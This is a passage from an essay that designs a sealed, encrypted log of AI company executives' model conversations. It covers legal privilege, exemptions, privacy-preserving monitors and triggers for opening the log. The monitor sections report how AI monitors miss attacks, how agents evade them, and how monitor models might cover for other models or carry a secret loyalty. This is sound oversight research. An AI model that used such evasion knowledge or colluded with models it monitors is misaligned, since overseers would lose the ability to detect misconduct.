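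The facts explain much of the difference between the rulings. Heppner had lawyers but acted without them, whereas Warner was representing herself. Heppner also claimed attorney-client privilege, which is easier to lose than work-product protection by telling an outsider. The judges also read the work-product doctrine differently. Patti applied a civil rule that covers material prepared by a party as well as by its lawyer, while Rakoff held that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking.

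The Texas Lawbook separates whether AI-assisted material is work product from whether using the AI waives that protection. In *Heppner*, Judge Rakoff held that the material was not work product and did not decide whether using the AI would have waived the protection. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reads *Heppner* as holding that sharing with AI waives work-product protection, but the opinion discusses waiver only for attorney-client privilege.

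*Heppner* also has some weaknesses as a precedent. Three Milbank lawyers point out in *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that prosecutors never documented which privacy terms governed Heppner's account, and that the judge ruled before the defence could file a written opposition.

Three later rulings favoured the person using the AI, as Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, explain.

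| Case | Court | Who used the AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Morgan v. V2X*, March | Federal court, Colorado | A self-represented litigant | Protected, but the litigant had to name the tool |
| *Tate v. Legacy*, 3 June | Texas Business Court | A company with lawyers | Mostly protected, but the court ordered some pages produced |
| *Assini v. Hayward*, 4 June | State trial court, New York | A self-represented defendant | The court blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for the whole account |

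*Tate* is closest to an executive's situation, because the company had lawyers and used ChatGPT in an ordinary business dispute. The judge read the conversations privately and ordered the company to hand over the pages that were not work product. All five rulings come from trial courts, and as of June no appeals court appeared to have settled the disagreement.

### When the company owns the model

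All five disputes involved a chatbot run by an outside company. When an AI company's executives use its own models, no outside provider sees the conversation, which removes one of Rakoff's objections. The others remain, because the model is not a lawyer and executives usually aren't either. Haynes Boone's *Work Product Protection Can Extend to a Litigant's AI Conversations*, written after *Tate*, reports that no court had ruled on business versions of chatbots whose contracts forbid training on conversations or sharing them.

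The executive would have a stronger claim to privilege if a lawyer had told them to use the model. Rakoff said Claude might then arguably have acted like a professional helping the lawyer, citing a line of cases that began in 1961 with one about an accountant. If a general counsel asked the chief executive to have the company's model organise the facts of a pending lawsuit, the log entries might well be privileged.

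This could also become a loophole. An obliging general counsel might instruct the chief executive to use the model for "all matters with legal implications", which could cover almost anything. Courts probably wouldn't accept that. In a 2025 copyright case against OpenAI, described by the law firm Fredrikson, the court refused to protect an internal spreadsheet evaluating employees' prompts, even though in-house counsel had allegedly asked for the spreadsheet. It was overwhelmingly about business and technical matters and contained no legal advice.

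When an executive is under investigation and their interests may conflict with the company's, the company often arranges a separate lawyer for them. If the executive prepares for meetings with that lawyer on the company's model, the company controls the conversation and any privilege in it. Using a public chatbot instead carries the risk that Heppner ran. The Milbank lawyers suggest that the executive's own lawyer supply a separate, confidential AI service. That service should be exempt from the sealed log if it runs an ordinary public model and has no access to the company's systems.

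### Would handing over the log waive privilege?

Handing the encrypted log to a custodian probably wouldn't waive privilege, though courts do not seem to have considered such an arrangement. Rakoff objected that Anthropic could read Heppner's conversations, train on them and pass them on. A custodian without the key can do none of this. In *Assini* the judge compared using ChatGPT to storing files in the cloud, where a provider's technical access doesn't automatically end legal protection. The custodian would have less access than an ordinary cloud provider.

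Key holders add some risk, because enough of them acting together could read the log. Their contract should forbid them to unlock anything before a trigger, state that the company is not waiving privilege, and require them to tell the company about any subpoena in time for it to object. Courts have taken such promises seriously. Mondaq's *AI on Trial* reports that the *Morgan* court required guarantees against data retention, model training and disclosure to third parties before a litigant could put confidential material into an AI tool. A log has to retain data, but the contract can still rule out model training and disclosure to third parties.

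Opening the log is riskier because voluntarily sharing material with any outsider usually waives attorney-client privilege, and sharing it with an adversary waives work-product protection. A regulator investigating the company could count as an adversary. In a 2002 case that Patti cites on waiver, a hospital company had given internal audits to the US Justice Department under a confidentiality agreement, and a federal appeals court ruled that private plaintiffs could then obtain them too. If an AI company opened its log to one agency, anyone suing the company might similarly be able to obtain it.

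A court order offers better protection. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(d), a federal judge can order that disclosure connected with a case before the court does not waive privilege, and the order binds other federal and state courts. An agreement between the parties binds only them unless the judge puts it into an order. But a judge can make such an order only once there is a case, so it would not cover a log that the key holders opened in response to a whistleblower's report to the board, for example.

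A company that is compelled to disclose privileged material generally doesn't waive privilege if it objected. An opponent might argue that the disclosure was voluntary because the company had agreed to the triggers years earlier. The safest course would be for a filter team to remove privileged entries before any investigator saw them.

Legislation could let AI companies give privileged material to assessors without waiving privilege towards anyone else. A US statute already does this for banks and their federal supervisors. Such a law would fit Anthropic's comparison of its embedded assessors to bank examiners.

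### How companies overuse the label

A dispute involving Meta shows why a company should not have the final say on what is privileged. School districts and US states are suing Meta over claims that its social media platforms addict young people. *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* (Atkins, 2026) reported the plaintiffs' complaint that Meta had belatedly handed over more than 73,841 documents it had first listed as privileged. The period for gathering evidence had ended months earlier.

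In August, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered whether a former Meta researcher could testify that in-house lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. She refused a blanket ban and said that lawyers "cannot shield business advice even when it involves risk". She considered a lawyer's comments on ongoing research to be business advice. Law360's *Meta Atty 'Absolutely Wrong' On Client Privilege, Judge Warns* reports that, around the same time, the judge called Meta's in-house lawyer "absolutely wrong" about the standard for privilege.

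The states then asked for a review of all of Meta's privilege claims. In September a federal judge in California ordered the company to re-examine 300 of them, according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation used in lists of withheld documents.

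The 300 claims may still be valid, since the order only required another look at them, and Meta has won some of these arguments. Gonzalez Rogers upheld its claim over one document that consisted entirely of a lawyer's opinion. In June a magistrate judge rejected the states' attempt to obtain Meta's lawyers' communications under the crime-fraud exception (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026). Still, it took determined opponents and several judges to get the documents that Meta had wrongly withheld. No opponent can check the labels in a sealed log until it is opened, which may be years later.

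### Merger talks

Someone who reads about a takeover before it is announced can make money by trading on it. If a company's shares trade at $40 and a buyer plans to offer $52, a reader who buys 10,000 shares could make about $120,000. This risk exists even if the AI company has no publicly traded shares, because the other company might. A leak can also push up the price and wreck the deal, or breach the confidentiality agreement the two companies signed.

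This secrecy matters until the companies announce the deal or abandon it, usually within months, although what a failed bidder learned about the other company's finances may stay sensitive for longer. The directors, bankers, lawyers and the other company already know about the talks. For large deals, the companies must also confidentially notify US antitrust agencies before completing the merger.

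Delaying disclosure until a deal is announced is therefore the natural protection, and it does little harm if the trigger concerns something that happened long ago. But delay could be dangerous in an emergency. An executive planning to seize power might want to buy a company that makes military drones, and investigators would need to read the log entries about the purchase before it went through. They could read them at once if they signed an agreement to keep them confidential and not to trade either company's shares. Everyone else would have to wait until the purchase was announced.

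The same arrangement would have worked for Krafton. Its chief executive might reasonably have wanted to keep his view of the studio's value from rival buyers, but not from a court.

### Complaints, health and whistleblowers

Executives may ask a model how to respond to a harassment complaint, whether an employee on sick leave is likely to return, or what to do about someone who has reported the company to a regulator. These employees did not choose to be in the log, and they could lose far more than the executive if it is opened. A disclosed illness can affect someone's prospects for the rest of their life, and a whistleblower may face retaliation from later employers.

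Human resources staff and the people handling a complaint usually need to know some of this information. The law often restricts wider access. US employers must generally keep employees' medical information confidential, and EU law requires organisations to protect the identity of people who report wrongdoing through official channels.

*Warner* also shows that these protections have exceptions. Patti privately read two reports on internal investigations at Gilbarco and ruled that the company could withhold them, because its lawyers and investigators had prepared them in anticipation of a lawsuit. But the company had already told Warner who had been interviewed. Patti also ordered Warner to sign releases for records held by two therapists and a doctor.

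Redacting names would usually be enough to protect employees' identities in a sealed log. Suppose a chief executive uploaded an anonymous complaint and asked, "Which of these six engineers probably wrote this?" Excluding the entry as a personnel matter would hide what may be an attempt to retaliate. If a reviewer replaced the engineers' names with the letters A to F, investigators could still see what the executive wanted. If each engineer kept the same letter throughout the log, investigators could also see that the executive later asked how to dismiss engineer C. Job titles and dates might still identify someone in a small team, so the reviewer would sometimes have to remove those too.

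### Trade secrets and classified work

An AI company's trade secrets include its training methods, unreleased products and security arrangements. A competitor who read them could save months of work, and a hacker could exploit the security details. A training technique may be obsolete or widely known within two years, but the design of a security system may stay sensitive for as long as the company uses it.

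Under US law, information remains a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Encrypting it and storing it under a contract that forbids disclosure should meet that standard. The law also protects people who disclose a trade secret confidentially to the government or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime. Trade secrecy is therefore a weak reason for keeping evidence of serious wrongdoing from investigators.

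Protecting trade secrets is a reason to limit what investigators see. An investigator asking whether an executive had ordered a model to be trained with a secret loyalty needs to know who requested the training run, what behaviour it was meant to produce and who approved it, but may not need the details that made the run efficient. The company shouldn't decide alone which details to withhold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment, and a company under investigation would have a stronger motive to redact than Anthropic had then.

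Logs of classified work need separate treatment, because an ordinary custodian or key holder could not lawfully read them. AI companies sell to defence and intelligence agencies, and an executive with a security clearance might use a model on a classified system. Under a 2009 executive order, US officials usually classify information for up to 10 or 25 years, and some of it for longer. Cleared officials with a need to know can read it, as can certain members of Congress and their staff.

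A log that excluded all classified work would miss some of the most important conversations, because someone trying to seize power might well have allies in the military. A second sealed log on government-approved systems would be better, with key holders who have security clearances and come from more than one branch of government. The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law. Courts already have procedures for classified evidence, including replacing secret documents with judge-approved summaries.

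### Personal use and the case for an "AI privilege"

People confide in chatbots about their marriages, health and finances, and executives presumably do too. These conversations could embarrass a person or expose them to blackmail for the rest of their life, and often nobody else has any right to know about them. They can still end up in court, and *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) cites a Washington Post finding that chat histories had already featured in 12 legal cases.

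OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the law should change. In June 2025, after a court ordered OpenAI to preserve users' conversations for a copyright lawsuit, he wrote that something like "AI privilege" might be needed. In the same posts, quoted by the software developer Willison, he compared talking to an AI to talking to a doctor or lawyer.

Altman (2025) made the case at greater length that September in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. He argued that AI accounts may be among the most personally sensitive accounts people ever have. Society protects what patients tell doctors because it benefits from their openness, and he wants the same protection for conversations with AI. He accepted exceptions. Automated systems would look for serious misuse, and humans might review the most critical risks, including threats to life and "societal-scale harm".

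An AI privilege on those terms would be compatible with a sealed log. An executive's questions about a divorce would stay private, but a plan to seize power would surely count as societal-scale harm. A log that nobody reads without a trigger might protect ordinary conversations better than the automated monitoring he accepts.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* gives several objections to a legal privilege for conversations with AI. Established privileges protect relationships with professionals who owe duties to their clients, and AI companies owe no comparable duties. Keeping conversations from a court is also hard to justify when the provider uses them for training or advertising. And a broad privilege would encourage people to hide ordinary business plans by putting them in chatbot conversations, which the article calls "privilege laundering". This last objection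 is especially strong for executives, because they have business plans to hide and lawyers who can advise them on how to do it.

Judges disagree about how much privacy users can now expect in their conversations with AI. Judge Rakoff quoted an earlier ruling that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily disclose to a public AI platform. The *Assini* judge found it "entirely reasonable" to expect some privacy.

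Executives could keep personal matters private without any new privilege. The company could tell them to handle those matters through a personal account with a public model, which the sealed log would not cover, instead of its internal systems. The public model would have the usual safeguards and no access to the company's code or computers. The sealed log would miss a plan like the one in the Krafton case if it were made there, but logging everything an executive asks any AI would be hard to enforce and to justify. Models that only insiders can use pose the greater danger, and executives should expect the company to log every use of them.

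### Would recorded leaders think less freely?

A good leader needs to consider bad ideas. A chief executive might ask for the best argument for firing half the staff, or how a dishonest competitor would respond to a new law, without intending to do anything wrong. Executives who worry about how such questions would look to a prosecutor may stop asking them and make worse decisions. A red-teaming exercise, in which people imagine how an attacker would behave, could look particularly bad out of context.

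The best evidence may come from the US Federal Reserve. For years, most members of its interest-rate committee didn't realise that their discussions were being preserved word for word. In 1993 the committee agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) found that members, especially less experienced ones, prepared more thoroughly but also conformed more. Hansen and his colleagues judged that the better preparation outweighed the added conformity.

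The Fed's members spoke in front of colleagues and knew the public would eventually read every word. An executive questioning a model has no audience to impress, and most entries in a sealed log would never be opened. The log would probably affect executives' thinking less, though those who doubted its security might still hold back.

Jonathon Penney (2016) found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in June 2013. This suggests that people may avoid lawful reading when they think someone is watching. But Penney studied ordinary readers who had not agreed to any monitoring, and he couldn't determine what they did instead.

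Executives might also take their questions elsewhere, as the Wall Street employees who used WhatsApp did. This seems more likely than a general decline in original thinking, because switching to another chatbot is easy. Their lawyers might encourage it too. The Milbank lawyers suggest that companies could discard employees' chats after 21 days unless a lawsuit requires keeping them, which is hard to reconcile with a log that lasts ten years. Both problems would be smaller if executives knew exactly what could open the log and trusted the key holders to refuse all other requests.

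### Who decides what is exempt?

A "private" button that let executives keep entries out of the log would make the log useless against anyone who meant to do harm, though it would be the simplest way to protect all these interests. Suppose an honest chief executive makes 10,000 entries a year and marks 300 as private. A dishonest one could mark the same 300 and another 30 that contain a plan to remove the board. An outsider would see 330 private entries instead of 300 and have no reason to worry.

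A button that stopped the server from making an entry would be worse than the ordinary misuse of privilege, because it would leave nothing for a judge to review. When Meta withheld documents, they still existed, and a judge could order the company to produce them. Letting the chief executive's staff or the general counsel press the button would help little, since they work for the chief executive.

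Executives could still be allowed to flag an entry when they make it, as long as the flag is only a claim that someone independent would later assess. The server would record and encrypt the entry as usual, and if the log were ever opened, the flag would send the entry to a filter team. The flag would become part of the record, so nobody could add it after an investigation began. Full exclusion would depend on which system the executive used, not on what they said about a conversation.

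| Interest | How long secrecy matters | Who may already know | Least intrusive protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's legal advice | Indefinitely, unless the company waives privilege | Its lawyers, directors and staff who need the advice | Filter team |
| An executive's own legal advice | Indefinitely, unless the executive waives privilege | The executive's lawyer | Filter team, or full exclusion if that lawyer supplies a separate public model |
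| Merger talks | Usually months | Directors, advisers, the other company and sometimes antitrust agencies | Delay, except for investigators who agree not to trade |
| Complaints, health and whistleblowers | Years, or a lifetime | The people concerned and those handling the case | Redaction of identifying details |
| Trade secrets | Until they are public or obsolete | Staff and assessors bound to confidentiality | Redaction of technical details |
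| Classified work | Often 10 to 25 years | Cleared officials with a need to know | Full exclusion from the ordinary log, with a separate classified log |
| Personal use | Often a lifetime | Often nobody | Full exclusion of personal accounts on public models, and redaction elsewhere |

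## Can software check the record without a person reading it?

A sealed log gives no early warning, while live review exposes everything the chief executive asks. As a compromise, an AI monitor could read the whole log in a protected environment and release only a very short result, usually "no alarm" but occasionally something like "entries 4,112 to 4,130 meet condition 3".

As far as public sources show, nobody has built software that does this for a company's executives. The nearest working system, Anthropic's Clio, summarises how large numbers of ordinary people use Claude. Most of the evidence on monitors' accuracy comes from monitoring AI agents.

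### The steps of a private check

1. Fix the questions. The company and the key holders agree on a short list of conditions in advance. Condition 3 might be "the user asks for a model to be trained to favour one person and to hide it".
2. Fingerprint the monitor. An independent assessor inspects the model, its instructions and the software that runs them, and the key holders publish a hash of the whole package.
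3. Decrypt inside secure hardware. The monitor runs in a secure area of a processor, which even the machine's owner cannot look into. The key holders release the keys for, say, the last three months only if the processor proves that the software running there has the published hash.
4. Limit the output. The software lets out "no alarm", or the number of a condition and a range of entries. It erases everything else, including the monitor's reasoning, when the run ends.
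5. Record the run. The custodian adds an entry to a separate hash chain with the date, the monitor's hash, the entries it covered and the result.

Since 2024, Apple has done something like steps 2 and 3 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes fingerprints of the server software, and the phone sends data only to servers that prove they are running it. But researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from secure hardware, sometimes by attaching equipment to it, so the machine that checks the record should be in the custodian's building, not the company's.

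The questions have to be fixed because even one-word answers can together reveal a lot. Twenty yes-or-no answers have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, so someone who could ask anything might need only twenty runs to find out which of a million things the chief executive was planning. The record of runs is needed because AI models do not always give the same answer twice. Without it, someone who wanted an alarm, or wanted to get rid of one, could keep running the monitor until it gave the answer they wanted.

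The drawback of regular checks is that the key holders would have to use their keys every few months instead of leaving them in a safe. The monitor could instead read each entry on the company's server before encryption, so nobody would need a key. But it would then run on machines the company controls, and it could not compare new entries with old ones.

### Clio and the 2026 pilot

In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe how Anthropic studies conversations without staff reading them. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar answers and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. Another model writes a title and summary for each remaining group. Analysts see only the groups, after a final check removes summaries that still contain private information.

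In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final output. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, processing a year of conversations from twenty executives, with 10,000 each, would cost less than $100, though a model capable of judging wrongdoing would probably cost more.

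In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups use the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, for their own research. A Stanford lab studied what work people hand to AI, an Oxford lab studied how people feel while using it, and METR studied how much time coding agents save. Each group received results based on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Stanford researchers found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations in their sample, which they had not expected from earlier research.

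Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) sets out the safeguards. The raw conversations never left Anthropic's servers. Its staff read all the group descriptions before releasing them, altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% in each study, and gave the researchers a brief reason each time. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. By contract, Anthropic could review the research only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy, and material that might help people break its rules, so the researchers were free to publish findings it disliked.

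The company still chose the partners, helped them word their questions, ran the software on its own machines, paid for the runs and had the final say on which results to share. It also left out business customers. These powers aren't sinister in a study of the public, but a company that had them over its chief executive's log could steer the questions or withhold the answer. Secure hardware and a fingerprinted monitor would remove the need to trust the company about which software ran and what it produced.

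The pilot also showed how hard it is to catch mistakes when nobody can read the conversations. Small changes in a question's wording can produce misleading categories. The partners therefore tried their questions first on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read, but some questions that worked there failed on real Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had distorted them. A monitor for executives would need testing on conversations like theirs, and very few of those are public. Former executives could perhaps write realistic test conversations.

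### Why one person is harder than a crowd

Clio protects people mainly by discarding small groups, but an alarm about a named executive concerns only one person. Under Anthropic's rules for the pilot, it is a harm if anyone can link an identifiable person to something they discussed with Claude, and an alarm is meant to make that link.

Clio's privacy protection is disputed even for large groups of users. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found that a determined attacker could sometimes extract private facts about a targeted person from a copy of Clio, and they doubt that the Imperial College audit ruled this out. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. Annamalai and colleagues want formal guarantees instead of layers of filters, and they point to Urania, a system that has them.

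The usual formal guarantee, differential privacy, would make an alarm useless. It requires that changing one conversation should barely change the chance of any result:

Pr(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result with a different conversation in its place)

The number ε sets how strict the guarantee is, and no setting can both hide what any one conversation contained and reliably report that one conversation was a plot. With ε = 1, a fairly strict setting, e^ε is about 2.7, so if a harmless conversation has a 0.1% chance of setting off the alarm, an incriminating one in its place can have at most a 0.27% chance. For the alarm to catch 80% of incriminating conversations at the same false-alarm rate, e^ε would have to be at least 800. That makes ε about 6.7, which leaves little of the protection.

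Mistakes also matter more in one person's record than in a study of many people. When Anthropic checked Clio by hand, roughly 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group. In a study of 250,000 people's chats, an error of that size would hardly affect the finding that more than half involved consequential work. For an executive with 10,000 conversations, it would mean about 300 wrong descriptions, any of which might make an innocent question look like a plot.

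An executive therefore cannot rely on the anonymity of a large group. The fixed questions and narrow output have to protect the executive's privacy instead, and they reveal almost nothing about someone who never sets off an alarm.

### How accurate are monitors?

OpenAI and Anthropic test their internal monitors partly on synthetic attacks, which are invented records of an AI agent doing something harmful. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 GovAI fellowship paper, concludes that outsiders cannot judge the monitors' overall effectiveness from what the two companies publish. Anthropic reports how often a monitor flags an attack, but not how often the later filters pass the attack on to a human reviewer. OpenAI's monitor caught everything employees reported, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. The study found no other company that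 had published anything on the subject.

It recommends that companies report five things, or in one case do them:

- the share of each kind of use that they monitor
- the share of test attacks that reach a human
- the share of those that the human escalates
- the delay before detection
- test attacks that resemble real ones

A scheme for executives could adopt all five, with the key holders running the tests.

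Anthropic's April 2026 risk update reports that one monitor caught 96% of attempts in a standard set of sabotage tests but only 72% of a set of invented single outputs. It also flagged 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic. A second stage discarded 95% of the flags from another monitor. When staff slipped five test attacks into a day's traffic, four got through to the end of this process, but five is too few to estimate the true rate reliably.

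The same document says that an attacker who knew certain strategies could make detection very unlikely, and that the safeguards "rely to a significant extent on security by obscurity". Anthropic thought its models were unlikely to exploit this weakness because they lacked the details, but a chief executive could ask for those details from the staff who built the monitor. So the key holders should probably publish only the monitor's hash and show its instructions to a few assessors.

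In January, METR (2026) published early results from a test in which AI agents did an ordinary software task while secretly doing another. Monitors scored each record for suspicion, and METR set the alarm threshold so that 5% of innocent records would set it off. More capable monitors caught more of the secret tasks, though more capable agents were also better at evading them. When monitors could see the reasoning of GPT-5, an OpenAI model, their average catch rate rose from 52% to 80%. Executives type their requests without writing out their reasoning first, so 52% may be the better guide to how often a monitor would catch them. But the test had only six main tasks and nine secret ones, and METR had not trained the agents to hide anything.

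Monitors in this test often detected the secret task but didn't flag it because they misjudged how suspicious it was. A monitor checking an executive's use would need good judgement most of all, because an odd request might have a good explanation.

A monitor may also score well because its tests were easy. Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, reports that one retired monitor's miss rate rose from under 1% to 23% when researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) prepared the attacks more carefully. When AISI used its own monitor to count AI models' attempts to cheat, it treated the counts as lower bounds. It makes sense to read "no alarm" the same way, since the monitor may have missed something.

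AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening. This would matter if an executive delegated a plan to AI agents, but much less for checking what the executive typed. A permanent log also has an advantage over live monitoring, because better monitors can recheck old entries, so an executive who gets past one monitor can't know what a later one will notice.

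Anthropic has shown that searching old records on a large scale is practical. After its models attacked real websites during tests, Anthropic used simple software to scan roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found all four known incidents. An earlier, narrower search had missed one because it did not cover the right transcripts.

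### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose twenty executives each have 10,000 conversations in a year, and two of these 200,000 conversations involve serious misuse. A monitor that catches 80% of such cases will flag 1.6 of them on average. If it also flags 0.1% of innocent conversations, it will raise about 200 false alarms. Only about 0.8% of its flags (1.6 ÷ 201.6) will then be real cases of misuse.

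| Innocent conversations flagged | False alarms a year | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,000 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 2,000 | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 20 | 7% |
| 0.001% | 2 | 44% |

The first row uses METR's threshold, and the second is close to the rate at which Anthropic's monitors flagged ordinary traffic in April. At either rate, a flag on an executive would be almost worthless as evidence. Only in the last row is a flag about as likely to be real as false.

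That row is less reassuring than it looks because it assumes two real cases a year among twenty people, which is pessimistic. If there were one real case every ten years, the monitor would raise about 20 false alarms in that time and have an 80% chance of catching the real case, so only about 4% of flags would be real. An innocent executive who stayed for ten years would have a 63% chance of being falsely flagged at least once.

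A false-alarm rate of 0.001% may be achievable for some kinds of use. By IT Brief UK's figures, OpenAI's monitor raised moderate alerts in between 0.001% and 0.01% of coding sessions, including alerts set off by deliberate tests. But coding sessions are more alike than a chief executive's questions, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many real problems the monitor missed. Testers would also need about 300,000 innocent conversations without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.001%.

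A second stage that discarded 95% of the 200 false alarms and kept four-fifths of the real alarms, as in Anthropic's small test, would leave 10 false alarms and about 1.3 real ones. The share of flags that are real would rise from 0.8% to about 11%, but the overall detection rate would fall from 80% to 64%.

Opening an executive's log to investigators on an alarm alone would therefore usually expose an innocent person. An alarm could still justify a smaller step, such as asking one independent reviewer to look at the flagged entries. The lack of an alarm also proves little, since the monitor in this example misses one case in five. A long scheme gives the monitor more chances to detect it. If the misses were independent, the monitor would miss all five incriminating conversations in a scheme only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). They would not be independent if the executive had learned to word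 requests so that the monitor did not flag them.

### Can the company's own monitor judge its chief executive?

An AI company's own model would be the most convenient monitor but probably the worst choice. If an executive had trained a secret loyalty into the company's models, the monitor might have it too and report "no alarm" whatever it read. The fingerprint would not reveal this, because it shows only that nobody has changed the monitor since the assessor inspected it.

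In April, Anthropic considered the related risk that the Claude models it uses to monitor other Claude models might cover for them. It thought this unlikely, partly because its researchers had spent tens of hours reading transcripts themselves. They chose many of the transcripts at random or by text search, so a dishonest monitor could not have steered them away from the evidence. Checking a sealed log this way would require unsealing it.

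The key holders could instead choose the monitor and use two models from different companies. A rival's model running inside secure hardware with no network connection could not send anything back to its maker. If each model caught 80% of real cases, wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent ones and made its mistakes independently of the other, requiring both to agree would cut false alarms from 200 to about 0.2 a year and detection from 80% to 64%. The actual reduction in false alarms would be smaller, because models trained on much the same text will often flag the same innocent conversations.

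Key holders could also test the monitor by planting invented plots in the account of a fictitious executive. If the monitor didn't flag the plots, the key holders would know that something was wrong. The tests would have to vary, and the company shouldn't know which account is fictitious. Otherwise, a corrupt monitor could work properly only during tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a small model that learned to fool a much larger monitor after training against it, so nobody at the company should be able to practise against the executives' monitor.

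### Patterns across sessions, and plans that only look sinister

A monitor that checks one conversation at a time will miss a plan spread over fifty harmless-looking ones. Clio offers some hope, because it found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, a pattern that was invisible in any single conversation. But it did so by comparing many accounts, and an executive may use only one.

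The monitor could instead write a short note on each conversation, keep the notes inside the secure hardware, and read three months of them together. An executive with 10,000 conversations a year would produce 2,500 notes a quarter. At 100 words each, that is 250,000 words, which the current models with the longest context windows can read at once. But the notes might leave out the detail that mattered, and monitors tend to do worse when the evidence is surrounded by a lot of harmless text.

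Judging whole quarters would also cut the number of judgements for twenty executives from 200,000 a year to 80. If two of the 80 quarters contained real misuse, a monitor that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise 0.8 false alarms a year, and about two-thirds of its flags would be real. But a 1% false-alarm rate would be much harder to achieve for quarters than for single conversations, since each judgement covers 2,500 conversations and almost any busy executive will have said something odd in that many. Nobody appears to have measured the false-alarm rate for whole quarters.

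Some lawful plans will look like plots however much the monitor reads. Chief executives try to replace directors, lobby for laws that favour their companies and keep takeovers secret. Monitors may also be biased towards finding wrongdoing. Anthropic warned its research partners that Clio's descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", and might label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". It also found that Claude, when asked what is wrong with a conversation, will find something wrong, and it recommends always allowing an answer such as "nothing notable".

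The best remedy is to write conditions about specific acts, such as "the user asks how to stop the log from recording" or "the user asks for a hidden instruction in a model's training." These require less guesswork than "the user is seeking too much power," though even they could describe a security test. Narrow conditions would miss an executive who planned a takeover entirely through legal lobbying, hiring and persuasion. No wording avoids this trade-off. To catch such a plan, a company would have to accept more false alarms and have a person judge each one.

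## What should open the seal?

A workable trigger for opening an executive's log would require more than a monitor's alarm but less than a criminal conviction. If an alarm were enough, most openings would expose innocent people, while waiting for a conviction would leave little to prevent. The trigger must specify in advance the event, the evidence required, who decides that the event has occurred, and how much of the log they may open.

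| Part | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Serious misconduct | An executive uses a company model to plan how to deceive or coerce directors |
| Evidence | Credible concerns | A dated, first-hand report and one piece of evidence that the reporter did not create |
| Who decides | The company | Three of five key holders, none of whom answers to the executive |
| How much | Relevant records | The executive's conversations with that model on the reported day and the days either side |

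If a trigger is worded vaguely, whoever interprets it controls the log. The chief executive's allies could keep the log sealed by deciding that nothing they had seen was serious, and a hostile director could open it by deciding that everything was relevant.

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) studies arrangements in which people deposit sensitive information with an agent who releases it only under agreed conditions. Most real examples leave the agent little discretion. The paper cites a Denver addiction clinic, which the economist Thomas Schelling described in 1971, where a doctor might write a letter to the state medical board confessing to illegal cocaine use. The clinic kept the letter in a safe and would send it if a random test found cocaine.

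An executive's log is a little like that letter, since it may hold incriminating material its author hopes will stay locked up. But a drug test gives a fairly clear result, and no such test exists for a plot to seize power. Key holders will need to use some judgement, so the rules should limit them to narrow questions, such as whether a document is genuine or whether a witness could have known what they claim.

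### Comparing the triggers

| Trigger | Who decides | What to open first | Likely false opening | Likely failure to open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court order or warrant | A judge | Entries named in the order | A plaintiff or prosecutor asks for far more than the case needs | The plan is not yet illegal, or the case takes months |
| Vote of independent directors | The other key holders, at the directors' request | Entries about one named act | Directors want ammunition in a dispute | Directors are loyal, afraid or already gone |
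| Whistleblower's report with corroboration | Key holders | A few days around the reported date | A coincidence seems to support a mistaken or malicious claim | Nobody else knew |
| Monitor's alarm | One independent reviewer | The flagged entries | An odd but innocent request | The executive words requests to avoid flags |
| Unexplained gap | Key holders, after the custodian's notice | The recorder's settings | An ordinary outage | The recorder skips chosen conversations without leaving a visible gap |
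| Serious incident | A regulator or assessor | Entries about the system involved | The executive had nothing to do with it | The company notices late or plays it down |
| Executive's departure | Nobody, since it is automatic | Nothing, but keep the keys | An ordinary retirement exposes years of private questions | The executive never leaves |
| Passage of time | Nobody, since the date is fixed | Nothing | Every innocent executive's log opens | The harm comes first |

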